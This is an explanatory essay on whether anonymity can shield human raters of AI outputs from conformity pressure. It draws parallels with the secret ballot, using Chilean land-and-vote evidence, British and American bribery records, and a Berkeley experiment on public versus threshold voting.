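# Secret ballots and rater anonymity as remedies for conformity pressure

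## What is rater anonymity meant to remove?

Raters judge the outputs of AI systems, and developers use their judgements to train or evaluate those systems. Rater anonymity means that nobody, including whoever collects the judgements, can link a judgement to the rater who made it. Chatbot developers collect these judgements in bulk because they can't directly write down what makes an answer good, and they treat the results as a record of what people prefer.

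That record can be distorted by conformity pressure, which is anything that moves a person's stated view towards what others approve of or say. For example, a rater might read two answers to a question about immigration, privately think the blunter one is better, and mark the other because a supervisor might look. Elections had the same problem when voters called out their choice in front of party agents, and almost all democracies eventually adopted the secret ballot. Rater anonymity applies the same remedy to AI. How much it can achieve depends on why raters conform, since hiding a rater's identity removes some reasons for conforming but not others.

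### How a rating reaches the model

Ratings usually shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Raters then compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

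The link between picks and numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, then

$$P(\text{a rater picks B}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will pick either one. If 60% of raters pick B, a model that fits this pair exactly will score B about 0.41 above A. The model is fitted only to the picks, so a vote cast out of nervousness counts the same as a sincere one. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says this single score combines helpfulness, honesty and tone with the annotator's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface. Developers then optimise heavily for that score.

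Human ratings may matter less than they used to, because developers now also train on synthetic supervision and on rewards that a program can check. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this possibility but argue that preference data remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. In those areas, raters are probably also most likely to feel that one of the two answers is the respectable one.

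### Why a rater might conform

The best-known name for the problem is preference falsification, which comes from the economist Timur Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which the person would express without social pressure, from the public preference the person actually conveys. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran spoke instead of "perceived social pressures". The word "perceived" matters because a rater who wrongly believes others are watching can still falsify a view.

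Rater anonymity acts directly on the part of conformity that comes from having an audience. The audience may be able to punish the rater, as a supervisor who can end a contract can, or only to disapprove. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard used the term normative influence for the pull to conform to someone's expectations. They predicted that this pull would weaken when a person perceives that nobody can identify the judgement as theirs.

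Anonymity works only if people believe their answers can't be traced. In one version of their experiment, Deutsch and Gerard put partitions between the participants, had them answer by pressing buttons, and told every one of them that he was "Subject No. 3". The experimenters assumed that each would realise the others could not tell which answers were his, but questionnaires afterwards showed that many had not. In another version, participants wrote their first judgement on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, and the experimenters suspected that people treated even this as a public commitment. Anonymity is therefore different from perceived secrecy, which is how far people believe that their answer cannot be traced. Doubt about secrecy isn't really a separate motive, since it matters only to people who fear an audience, but it can leave in place pressure that anonymity could have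 removed.

Some people conform because they take what others say as evidence about reality, which Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. The economist Eric Rasmusen, reviewing Kuran's book, gives the example of a party in a Korean restaurant that defers to one person's judgement about the dishes. He complains that Kuran never fully works this sort of deference into his theory, which is fair, since nobody at that table is lying. The open textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* says that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, meaning that the opinion itself changes. A rater who concludes that A must be better because most colleagues marked it will mark A even in private. Hiding the rater's identity from the colleagues would not prevent this, though hiding their answers from the rater might.

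The last cause is an internalised norm, a social rule that someone follows even when no one could know they had broken it. A rater who feels that it is wrong to prefer a cruel joke, however funny, may mark it down even when nobody is looking. Deutsch and Gerard held that normative influence could also come from a person's expectations of themselves, with guilt or anxiety as the penalty.

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, summarised his half-century-old theory, which sorts influence by the conditions under which it shows. People comply to gain a reward or approval, and their compliance depends on surveillance. In identification, people act out a role or relationship that matters to them, and the behaviour lasts as long as that role is on their mind. Internalised behaviour fits the person's own values and shows whenever those values are relevant. In Kelman's original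 test, published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision. The speaker had power over resources, was attractive, was credible, or had none of these advantages. The students then filled in questionnaires under different conditions. Opinion change depended on surveillance by the speaker when he was powerful, but not when he was credible.

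Identification is the difficult category for AI ratings. A rater following a company's guidelines may answer as "a good annotator" would, without fearing anyone or holding the guidelines as personal values, and anonymity does not remove that role.

A rater may also have no private preference to hide, in which case anonymity cannot recover a true rating. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 25 of them to "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them. One annotator had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

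### Anonymous, confidential, unobserved

People use "confidential", "anonymous" and "unobserved" loosely, but each gives raters a different protection. Under confidentiality, the collector can link answers to people but promises not to reveal the link. Under anonymity, there is no link to reveal. Raters are unobserved when nobody watches them choose. If an employee fills in an unsigned form while a colleague reads over their shoulder, the form is anonymous but the employee is observed. Someone who rates chatbot answers alone at home through a personal account is unobserved but identifiable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets sometimes carry rater IDs. If the collector can match those IDs to people, raters have at most confidentiality.

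Britain moved to paper ballots in 1872, but the secrecy promised to voters had an exception. If someone petitioned against an election result, the legal proceedings could in principle reconnect a voter with his ballot (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016, *The Causes and Consequences of Secret Ballot Reform*).

Teorell and colleagues take their standard from the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan, who in 1961 named two conditions for a secret vote. The first is that voters can keep their choice private from people they don't want to know, and so avoid sanctions. The second is that the system makes it "impossible for the voter to prove how he voted", even to people the voter would like to tell. This guards against bribery and threats, because a voter who can't prove a choice can take the money, or agree to a boss's demand, and still vote as they like.

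Secrecy therefore cannot be optional. Buchstein (2010), in *Public Voting and Political Modernization*, stresses that electoral authorities impose secrecy on voters to stop them from "voluntarily" voting in the open. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* makes secrecy a duty as well as a right, and disqualifies any ballot whose content the voter discloses. Buchstein worries about online voting because it makes the individual, rather than the state, responsible for guaranteeing secrecy. He calls the result the "observable vote".

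Rating from a home computer is much like that. Even if a platform deleted every name it holds, a rater could still take a screenshot, so a team leader could ask for one. Rokkan's first condition would hold against the platform, but his second would fail.

Teorell and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who objected to secret voting because he thought voting was a public duty that people should perform "under the eye and criticism of the public". A version of his argument applies to raters. Someone who knows that nobody can trace a rating has less reason to falsify it, but also less reason to read both responses to the end.

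### Why more raters do not help

Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters privately prefer response B to response A, meaning that they would pick B on their own reading, before knowing what anyone else thought or wanted. In a sample of 1,000 raters that matches the pool, 600 prefer B, but 200 of them report A. The other 400 raters prefer A and say so. B gets 40% of the votes and loses, though it would have won by twenty points if all the raters had reported their private preferences.

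Collecting more ratings reduces the sampling error. The standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ raters is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 raters and 0.05 points for a million. But a third of B's supporters still report A, so B still gets 40% from the million raters, which is below its true share.

Careless mistakes behave differently. If one rater in ten hit the wrong button, whichever response they preferred, B would get 58%: 540 of its own supporters plus 40 strays. Undirected errors of that sort blur the result without reversing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the directed kind as

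$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the undistorted share, $f$ is the fraction of ratings made under distorting conditions, and $\delta$ is how far those conditions move the probability of a pick. The number of raters appears nowhere in it. In the example $f\delta$ is −0.20. Their own concern is raters under psychological strain, and they say plainly that nobody has measured the size of the effect in real systems, but the same algebra covers social pressure.

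This can happen even if raters don't copy or know one another, as long as they lean the same way. Correlated answers, which can arise when raters work for one vendor under one set of rules, are a further problem because they make the estimate less precise, though they don't change the size of the shift $f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that with clusters of 200 workers and a modest correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

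Suppose the 1,000 raters are now anonymous and believe that they are. If an audience caused 120 of the 200 switches, those 120 raters go back to B, which rises to 52% and wins. The other 80 still switch, because they were trusting their colleagues' judgement or following their own sense of what they ought to say. If the audience caused only 50 of the switches, B reaches 45% and still loses.

Training then magnifies the difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an idealised version of the last stage, which multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. For illustration, the table assumes that the model initially gave A and B equally often, that these are its only two responses, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1.

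| Switches that anonymity undoes | B's share of ratings | Fitted score of B minus A | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 50 of 200 | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 120 of 200 | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| 200 of 200 | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |

Real training is more complicated, and a different $\lambda$ would give milder or more severe results. Still, a partial remedy can help a lot if it moves B past the halfway mark, but only a little otherwise.

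The example also assumes that every switch runs towards A, which may not hold for real ratings. If some of A's supporters had reported B, only the net movement would count. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three sets of human preference data and found that raters in two of them, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, often favoured responses that validated the user, while raters in the third, Community Alignment, often marked such responses down. Agreeing with users isn't the same as conforming to an audience, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that all raters lean the same way.

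With the numbers above, anonymity changes the winner only if an audience caused more than 100 of the 200 switches. The ratings alone can't show how many it caused, because a rater who fears a supervisor and a rater who follows a private scruple both mark A. That figure has to come from cases where someone removed the audience and compared the answers. Those comparisons need to show how much conformity disappears when people are anonymous, how much remains because they doubt their anonymity, and how much never depended on an audience.

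## Did the secret ballot change election results?

Many governments have made voting secret, and for a few of these reforms the records are good enough to compare votes before and after. In Chile, the clearest case, right-wing parties did best where many voters lived and worked on a landlord's estate, until a new ballot paper largely ended that pattern in 1958. In Britain and the United States, secrecy made votes harder to buy, but politicians turned to other kinds of cheating. In Brazil, the new ballot also left many illiterate people unable to cast a valid vote.

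### Voting aloud

Before 1872, British voters named their candidate aloud in a public place, usually the town hall but sometimes a church or marketplace, while party agents listened. A poll clerk wrote down each voter's name, occupation and address next to his choice, and Teorell and colleagues point out that anyone could look up a vote in such a register long afterwards.

Landlords benefited most from open voting. Baland and Robinson's *Land and Power* (2008) quotes Lord Stanley, who remarked in 1841 that people forecast an English county election by counting the great landowners and their tenants. It also cites the historian Frank O'Gorman's estimate that by 1807 such patronage had settled 300 parliamentary seats in advance. The economist David Ricardo complained in 1824 that under this system the vote really belonged to the landlord.

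### Three reforms under one name

The phrase "secret ballot" covers three changes, and countries rarely made them all at once.

Britain moved from spoken to written votes in 1872, and Denmark did so in 1901. Written voting did not keep everyone's vote secret, because an illiterate British voter could still tell the poll clerk his choice, often with party agents in the room.

Another safeguard was official printing. American parties printed their own ballots in different sizes and colours, so their watchers could see which one a voter was carrying. In Germany, voters had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents, and a poor man in the countryside could often get only the squire's. When Costa Rica adopted paper ballots in 1925 but left the printing to the parties, a newspaper called the result a "caricature of the secret ballot". The colony of Victoria had dealt with this problem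 in 1856 by adopting what is now called the Australian ballot, a uniform official paper that lists all the candidates and that the voter marks in private. The other Australian colonies followed within ten years, and in 1888 Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt it for all its elections. Some countries chose a French alternative, in which voters put a party's ballot into a uniform envelope.

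The remaining change was to the polling station, where voters need a screen to choose behind and a secure box that mixes their ballots with everyone else's. In Imperial Germany, the chairman of the election panel put each ballot into the urn himself, so an experienced chairman had many chances to work out how people had voted. Germany required standard envelopes and a more secure booth from 1903, and standard urns from 1913. France promised a secret vote in its 1848 constitution but did not introduce the *isoloir*, a shielded compartment, until 1913. Before then, officials could tell ballots apart by their thickness, colour or size and pass the information to local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer.

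This makes it hard to say when a country adopted the secret ballot, as Sweden shows. Some Swedish voters were already using sealed tickets in the eighteenth century. Votes for one of the chambers were then weighted by how much tax the voter paid, so a sealed ticket could still identify a very rich voter. The parliamentary reform of 1866 established paper ballots, though some rural voters could still vote aloud in indirect elections until the early twentieth century. Polling booths had to have proper screens from 1911. The parties went on printing their own ballots, and in 1948 they failed to agree on a standard envelope even after complaints that people could guess a vote from the envelope's thickness. The state took over printing ballots and envelopes only around 1970. Even now a Swede may pick up a party's ballot in front of others, which falls short of Rokkan's condition that voters should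 be unable to prove how they voted.

So 1866, 1911 and 1970 are all defensible dates, which is why Teorell and colleagues decline to publish a table of dates. The choice of date can also affect the findings, since a researcher who treats the arrival of paper ballots as the reform might find no effect because the parties still printed the ballots and could see every vote.

### How Chilean landlords controlled votes

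Chile abolished open voting in 1925 but let each party print its own ballots. Anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot, which made the choice easy to find out. *The political value of land* (Baland and Robinson, 2012), a follow-up study of land prices, cites an account of landlords who gave their workers the ballot of the party they favoured and arranged transport to the polls. Landlords had often registered these workers to vote, teaching them to sign their names because the law required voters to be able to read and write.

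Landowners most closely controlled the *inquilinos*, who lived on an estate under a long-term and often hereditary arrangement with its owner. They were better off than most farm labourers and had more to lose. An owner could evict them and question anyone who visited their homes. A former interior minister recalled that in the 1940s police would arrive at a striking estate with a convoy of trucks, ask the strikers to stand to one side, and drive them away with their families, dogs and chickens.

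Baland and Robinson's explanation of why the threat worked starts with pay. A landlord can't watch every worker all day, so he makes the job worth keeping by paying more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Call this extra $R$. Suppose that a political party would pay $b$ for the worker's vote, and that voting for his own side is worth $v$ to him. If he left the estate he could have both, but he would lose the extra pay. He therefore stays and votes as the landlord wishes if

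$$R \ge b + v.$$

For example, if living on the estate is worth 100 pesos more to a worker than life outside, while leaving would bring him 40 pesos for his vote and a satisfaction he values at 30, he stays. The landlord controls the worker's vote by making a good job depend on it, without beating or bribing him, and can then sell the vote to a party. In the model, buying votes from landlords costs parties less than buying them from independent voters.

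All of this requires the landlord to know how the worker voted. The model also predicts that landlords would have much less influence over day labourers, who had little to lose if they were dismissed.

### Before and after 1958

On 31 May 1958, Chile passed a law that gave each voter a single official ballot listing every party's candidates. Baland and Robinson found no research on why the government did this. They suspect that Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator who had returned as elected president, wanted to upset the balance of power. If so, the timing had little to do with conditions in any particular municipality, which makes a comparison between municipalities more convincing.

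Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965, the closest to the two agricultural censuses that counted resident workers. They dropped areas where the census and electoral boundaries did not match, which left 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They divided these at the median of about 13 resident workers per 100 registered voters.

| Share of the vote for the right | 1957 | 1965 | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the 1957 vote |
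|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with few resident workers | 32.1% | 15.9% | 16.2 | 50% |
| Municipalities with many resident workers | 49.1% | 18.8% | 30.3 | 62% |
| Gap between them | 17.0 | 2.9 | 14.1 | |

The gap shrank from 17 points to less than 3. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right's share of the vote fell from 70.2% in 1957 to 22.5% in 1965. In Baland and Robinson's regressions on the same data, an increase of one standard deviation in resident workers per voter was associated with 6.1 more points for the right in 1957 and no more in 1965. In 1957 the right did no better where there were more farm workers of other kinds, and if anything did slightly worse. This fits the idea that landlords' power came from offering jobs worth keeping.

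Baland and Robinson, however, could see only how municipalities voted, not how individual resident workers did. The right was losing support everywhere, and it could lose the most points where its share had been highest. As the table's last column shows, its proportional losses differed much less between municipalities than its losses in points. If a national slump had halved the right's vote in every municipality, its share in those with many resident workers would have fallen to about 24%, and the secret ballot would be needed to explain only the remaining 5 or 6 points of the drop.

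An earlier slump in the right's vote is good evidence against this reading. In 1953, amid enthusiasm for Ibáñez, the right's average share across these municipalities fell from 48.1% to 32.7%. If slumps reduced the differences between municipalities, the link between resident workers and right-wing votes should have weakened by about a third that year. Baland and Robinson found no weakening, and the link was about as strong in 1957 as in 1949.

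The rise of the Christian Democrats is a more serious rival explanation. The party, founded in 1957, took an average of 37.1% in 1965, up from 6.9% for its predecessors in 1957. Its candidate, Eduardo Frei, had won the presidency the year before. By the 1960s the party was combining Catholic doctrine with social reform, which appealed to rural voters, and perhaps it would have beaten the right in the countryside under any ballot. Baland and Robinson reply that the party had done worse in places with many resident workers than elsewhere, and that this gap had disappeared by 1965. That would be expected if secrecy had freed those workers to choose the party, but also if the party had become popular in the countryside for other reasons.

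The timing of the right's losses is more helpful. By 1961, three years after the reform but before Frei's victory, the right's average share had fallen by 5.5 points, only about a quarter of what it would lose by 1965. Yet estimates covering all five elections from 1949 to 1965 suggest that about three-fifths of the weakening in the link between the right's share and resident workers had already happened. In Colchagua, the right had already lost 21 points. The Christian Democrats probably account for much of the right's national collapse, but the right had begun to lose control of the estates before the Christian Democrats' great success.

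Chile also gained many voters. The average municipality in the sample cast 2,876 votes in 1957 and 7,248 in 1965. If the right had kept all its 1957 votes, including those of the landlords' workers, and won none of the new ones, its share would have fallen from 40.7% to about 16%. Its actual average in 1965 was 17.4%, so the new voters could account for the fall even if no workers changed sides.

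However, in the Central Valley, where resident workers were most common, the right also lost votes in absolute numbers. New voters alone can't explain that. Baland and Robinson also tried out different assumptions about who the new voters were:

- If every group registered at the same pace, the link between resident workers and the right had vanished by 1965.
- If a constant proportion of resident workers voted, and the growth came from everyone else, the link weakened significantly, but the fall was no longer significant once each province could follow its own trend.
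- If the number of resident workers who voted stayed fixed, there was no significant weakening at all.

They consider the last assumption the least plausible, and the right's loss of actual votes in the Central Valley is a good reason to agree. The secret ballot almost certainly weakened the landlords' control over votes, but 14.1 points is only a rough estimate of how much.

*Land and Power*, a 2006 working paper by Baland and Robinson with the same title as the later article, reported the same falls of 30.3 and 16.2 points. It left out the 1953 election as too unusual. The article added both 1949 and 1953, so the best evidence against a general slump was not in the working paper. Both versions give the fall in Colchagua as 48.1 points, although 70.2 minus 22.5 is 47.7.

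### The price of land

If controlling workers' votes was valuable to landlords, land that came with workers should have cost more than its crops justified, and its price should have fallen once landlords could no longer see how workers voted. To test this, Baland and Robinson went through the weekly property advertisements in *El Mercurio*, Chile's main national newspaper, from August 1956 to December 1960. They found 1,117 farms of more than 50 hectares with a stated size, price and province.

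The average inflation-adjusted asking price for land fell 36% after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos per hectare. Prices fell 40% in the two regions with the most resident workers and 36% in the rest of the country. Because this difference is small, the evidence that the ballot affected prices depends on regressions that also control for farm size, province and trends over time. In these regressions, prices fell further where resident workers made up more of the farm workforce, and the reform had no effect beyond this. A 2006 draft of the study attributes a fall of about 25% to resident workers in a province with the average number of them. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes an abstract that gives a figure of about 26% for areas where these ties predominated.

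Baland and Robinson also directly estimated how much a lifetime of controlled votes would add to the value of a large farm. They used the prices politicians had paid for votes in 1915, adjusted for inflation and the larger electorate. The votes of the resident workers alone came to between 2.6% and 8.5% of the farm's value. The total reached 26.3% only on the most generous assumptions, with every employee under the landlord's control. The calculation leaves out the elected office and influence over policy that landlords also got from their workers' votes, but the gap between the two estimates is still wide.

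Landowners might instead have feared that a freer electorate would elect a government that would confiscate their land. Baland and Robinson reply that the president elected in 1958 was a Conservative, that share prices rose after his victory, and that Chile did not pass its law for expropriating farms because of their size until 1967. They admit they can't entirely rule out another explanation, that some people who had bought land to protect their savings from inflation may have sold it once prices steadied after 1958. The advertisements also give asking prices, not sale prices. The land prices are weaker evidence about votes than the election results, but they come from a different source and support the same conclusion.

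### Bribery after the secret ballot

Bribery may already have been declining when countries adopted the secret ballot, so a simple before-and-after comparison could give the ballot too much credit. Teorell and colleagues describe how this might happen. As wages rise, voters want more money for their votes, and as workers find it easier to change jobs, threats become less effective. Politicians then have less reason to defend open voting, and reformers get their way. Teorell and colleagues also summarise a 2016 study of 14 countries by Aidt and Jensen, which found that richer countries tended to adopt the secret ballot sooner.

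Kam's study of Britain, which Teorell and colleagues also summarise, suggests that the law had an effect of its own. Kam collected the prices of bribes from petitions challenging the results of 500 elections between 1820 and 1906. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, halved the price of a bribe, to below the level of wages. Candidates were now buying only a promise to vote for them, though some presumably still expected voters to keep it.

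Candidates also spent a larger share of their money on things they could still see, paying likely supporters to turn up and giving voters food and drink. Although votes were now secret, candidates could still see who came to the polling station. Teorell and colleagues see a parallel in New York State, where Cox and Kousser argued in 1981 that reform may also have led politicians to switch from one kind of bribery to another.

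Kuo and Teorell found a similar substitution in the United States, using 465 petitions to the House of Representatives between 1860 and 1940. As states adopted the Australian ballot in the 1890s, accusations of bribery and intimidation fell, while accusations of padded electoral rolls and stuffed ballot boxes rose. Lehoucq studied more than 1,200 accusations of fraud in Costa Rica from 1901 to 1948. After the country adopted the Australian ballot in 1927, complaints about minor breaches, such as polling stations opening late, died out, and parties began to denounce more serious frauds.

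Losing parties filed most of these petitions, and a secret ballot makes bribery harder to prove as well as less useful. Some of the fall in bribery accusations may therefore mean only that losers had stopped making a charge they couldn't support. But that doesn't explain why complaints about ballot boxes increased, and the British evidence on prices doesn't have the same weakness.

### People who stopped voting

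A ballot that lists every candidate is harder to use than one a party has already printed, because voters have to read it. Brazil introduced the Australian ballot in 1955, starting with presidential and vice-presidential elections. Using municipal results, Gingerich (2014) found that blank and invalid votes increased, probably because people who couldn't read could no longer vote effectively. The right lost strength in the national Congress, as it had in Chile, but thousands of poor voters also lost an effective vote.

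The effect on turnout is disputed in the American case too. Some scholars argue that the secret ballot did more to reduce turnout than to end fraud. American critics of open voting in the 1870s believed that it helped urban party machines inflate turnout among poor and often immigrant voters. On this account, turnout fell because the machines could no longer check how the people they paid had voted, and so stopped bringing them to the polls. The alternative explanation is that, as in Brazil, people who wanted to vote couldn't manage the new ballot paper.

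These explanations have different implications for how well the results reflected people's views. The results lose no real opinion when someone who voted only because a party was paying, and for whichever candidate it named, stays at home, but they do lose one when someone stays at home because they can't read the ballot. One could try to tell the explanations apart by checking whether turnout fell most where parties had spent the most money or where the fewest people could read, and whether spoiled ballots became more common. Teorell and colleagues, who are mainly interested in which social class gained from the reforms, think both effects could have been at work in the same country.

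That would also explain why secrecy doesn't consistently help one side of politics. It can move results to the left by freeing poor workers from pressure by their employers, or to the right by keeping poor voters away from the polls. Similarly, if making ratings private also makes rating harder, for example by adding steps before a rater can submit an answer, the ratings might change because raters answered more honestly or because some of them gave up.

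### Threats and payments that needed a witness

In 1863, a landlord in Prussian Silesia threatened to punish people who voted against the king's ministers. He said he would dismiss the workers on his estates and in his forests, give notice to the supervisors, and settle his accounts with the merchants who dealt with them. These threats, like most bribes, depended on knowing how people voted, and the reforms removed this kind of pressure.

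A secret ballot does not protect political acts that others can see. Baland and Robinson note that even when the ballot is effectively secret, an employer can threaten dismissal to discourage workers from joining a union or a demonstration. British candidates had earlier taken advantage of the same limit by paying people to turn up to vote, because they could still see who did.

A rater can be in much the same position as a resident worker. If rating pays better than the other work available, and the company can see each person's answers and end their contract, the condition $R \ge b + v$ applies almost unchanged. There may be no one offering to buy the rater's honest answer, so $b$ may be zero, and a rater surely places a smaller value $v$ on marking the better of two chatbot replies than a Chilean socialist placed on voting for his party. A fairly small amount of extra pay could therefore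 make a rater comply.

Voters in these cases risked losing a home, job or payment, but many people conform under much less pressure. Chile's 1958 secret ballot gave the same secrecy to workers who voted for the right to avoid their neighbours' disapproval and to those who did so for fear of eviction, and nobody can tell the two groups apart from the election returns.

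## Does privacy matter when the only penalty is disapproval?

To measure the effect of disapproval alone, researchers have to give voters an audience that can't sack, evict or pay them. Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, tested this with 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, who voted on a contentious campus policy. Disclosure through a list emailed to other students in the experiment cut the vote for the less respectable side almost in half.

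### A campus vote with and without names

The proposal read: "The university should allow transgender women to compete in women's collegiate sports." Students could vote for it, vote against it or abstain. They knew that the chancellor would receive the overall result, which might inform university policy.

Berkeley leans heavily left, and 75.5% of participants called themselves liberal, while 7.4% called themselves conservative. After the vote, 79.9% said it was more acceptable on campus to speak for the proposal than against it, so Braghieri and colleagues treat a vote against as the controversial choice. They picked the subject partly because earlier research at Berkeley had found strong pressure around it, so a large effect was more likely here than on most questions.

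Braghieri and colleagues randomly divided the students into three groups. They told the anonymous group that nobody would ever link a vote to a name, and the campus laboratory later emailed these students a list of participants that showed no votes. Students in the public group knew that their list would show each person's vote next to their name, with a blank for anyone who abstained. The third group used threshold voting, which shows a person's vote next to their name only if enough others voted the same way.

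| | Anonymous (106 students) | Public (105) | Threshold (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against the proposal | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted for the proposal | 34.9% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Votes for, as a share of votes cast | 44.6% | 63.6% | 48.6% |

The proposal lost by 46 votes to 37 in the anonymous group but won by 42 to 24 in the public group. Abstention was about 70% higher when votes were public. The groups were similar in politics and background, so apart from chance they differed only in whether votes were public.

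Chance matters here because the laboratory could not recruit the roughly 1,200 participants that Braghieri and colleagues had planned for. If five of the 46 anonymous opponents had voted the other way, the proposal would have won in private too, so it is uncertain whether Berkeley students as a whole privately reject it. The 20.5-point fall in votes against is more certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 33 points, and the comparison was pre-registered. The fall was 24.6 points among the 182 students across the three groups who passed the comprehension check on the first attempt. The evidence is weaker for the gap between public and anonymous voting in the last row of the table. Its interval is about 3 to 35 points, and the paper's appendix lists this outcome as not pre-registered, although a note to the main figure describes it as pre-registered.

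### Most of the lost votes became blanks

Most of the change at Berkeley was toward abstention, which is milder than preference falsification. Votes against were 20.5 percentage points lower in the public group than in the anonymous group, while abstentions were 15.4 points higher and votes for the proposal only 5.1 points higher. Some supporters may also have abstained in public, in which case more opponents must have switched sides than the net 5.1-point difference suggests.

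Abstentions could have reversed the majority without anyone voting against their own view. If all the extra abstainers were opponents and nobody had switched sides, supporters' share of those voting would have risen from 44.6% to about 55%.

A rater who must choose response A or response B can't abstain, as some Berkeley students did. With those students forced to vote in public, the proposal would have received about 51% of the votes if they had all voted honestly and about 71% if they had all given the respectable answer. The actual result would depend on how much people dislike lying compared with how much they dislike having their views seen, which the experiment didn't measure. A forced choice might produce more falsification than Berkeley's voters showed. Letting raters skip uncomfortable comparisons would reduce the false picks, but the people who skipped would probably be disproportionately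 those with the less respectable view, so the ratings would still lean toward the respectable one.

### Showing a name only in company

Students in the threshold group voted first and then chose a disclosure threshold, the share of voters who had to agree with them before their own vote became public. If 40% of voters opposed the proposal, an opponent who had chosen 30% would be listed as an opponent. One who had chosen 75% would be listed with a blank beside their name, like someone who had abstained. A threshold of 0% meant the vote would always appear, and 100% meant it never would. Because most people don't have such a number in mind, Braghieri and colleagues determined each student's threshold by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a given level of agreement would be enough.

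The threshold group voted much as the anonymous group had, and 29 of its 87 members ended up with their votes on the list. Opponents wanted more people alongside them than supporters did, with a median threshold of 75% compared with 45%.

Braghieri and colleagues describe the threshold and anonymous results as statistically indistinguishable, but a sample this small cannot rule out a large difference. On votes against, the threshold group could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points below the anonymous group to 13 points above it. On the share of votes cast, the interval extends to 20 points in favour of the proposal, which is as large as the whole effect of public voting. The experiment gives good evidence that threshold voting distorts less than public voting, but only suggestive evidence that it distorts no more than anonymous voting.

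Their theory offers three reasons why it might work. Some people dislike publicity whatever their opinion, and they can set 100% and vote in peace. Some worry about being wrong, and they can arrange to appear only when many others have reached the same conclusion. The remaining reason is safety in numbers. In the model, the expected stigma from backing the controversial option is

$$\eta \times \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\mu},\, M\right) \times P,$$

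where $\eta$ is how much the person minds stigma, $\mu$ is the share of votes the controversial option received, $M$ is a cap that keeps the cost finite, and $P$ is the probability that the audience assigns to this person having voted for it. A known supporter of an option with 10% of the vote pays ten times $\eta$, but one whose option has 50% pays only twice $\eta$. A high threshold lets a person wait for the cheaper situation.

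People whose votes stay hidden still have a $P$ above zero, because the audience can guess. They are protected because a blank can have an innocent explanation. About a fifth of the anonymous group abstained when they had nothing to hide, so a blank on the threshold list could easily belong to someone who was busy or indifferent. Where almost everyone votes, a blank starts to look like an attempt to hide something. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that organisers could then pick some people at random to vote anonymously, which would give everyone else an excuse for a blank.

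The model also works only if the stigma is moderate. If $\eta$ is too high, a person who privately favours the controversial option does better to vote for the respectable one and set a low threshold, so that everyone sees the vote. This is possible because threshold voting lets voters prove how they voted, which Stein Rokkan's second condition for a secret ballot rules out. A manager could exploit this by telling staff to vote for a proposal and set their thresholds at 0%, since anyone whose vote was missing from the list would have disobeyed. Nobody had that kind of power over the Berkeley students. Threshold voting therefore looks better suited to protecting people from disapproval than from coercion.

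Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, raises another problem. The threshold counts everyone who agrees, including people whose votes stay hidden, but someone under attack gets protection from allies who are publicly on the record. At Berkeley, 51.4% of the threshold group's votes were against the proposal, so an opponent who had asked for 50% was named. Only 11 of the 37 opponents were named, which left that student with ten named allies. Because 18 of the 35 supporters were named, the named votes alone suggested that 62% favoured the proposal, almost the same misleading figure as in the public group. Readers had to check the published totals to see that most votes were against it.

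Cashman proposes a rule that counts public allies instead. Imagine that one employee has already signed an open letter criticising an employer, and four others would like to sign. The first wants at least two names on the letter, including their own, the second wants three, and the last two each want five. If people sign one at a time, the letter stops at three names, because a fourth signature would bring it only to four. Under what Cashman calls a social assurance contract, an administrator collects signatures privately and publishes them only when the group is large enough to satisfy everyone in it. The last two sign in private, and the letter goes from three names to five at once. If the group never becomes large enough, the signatures stay private.

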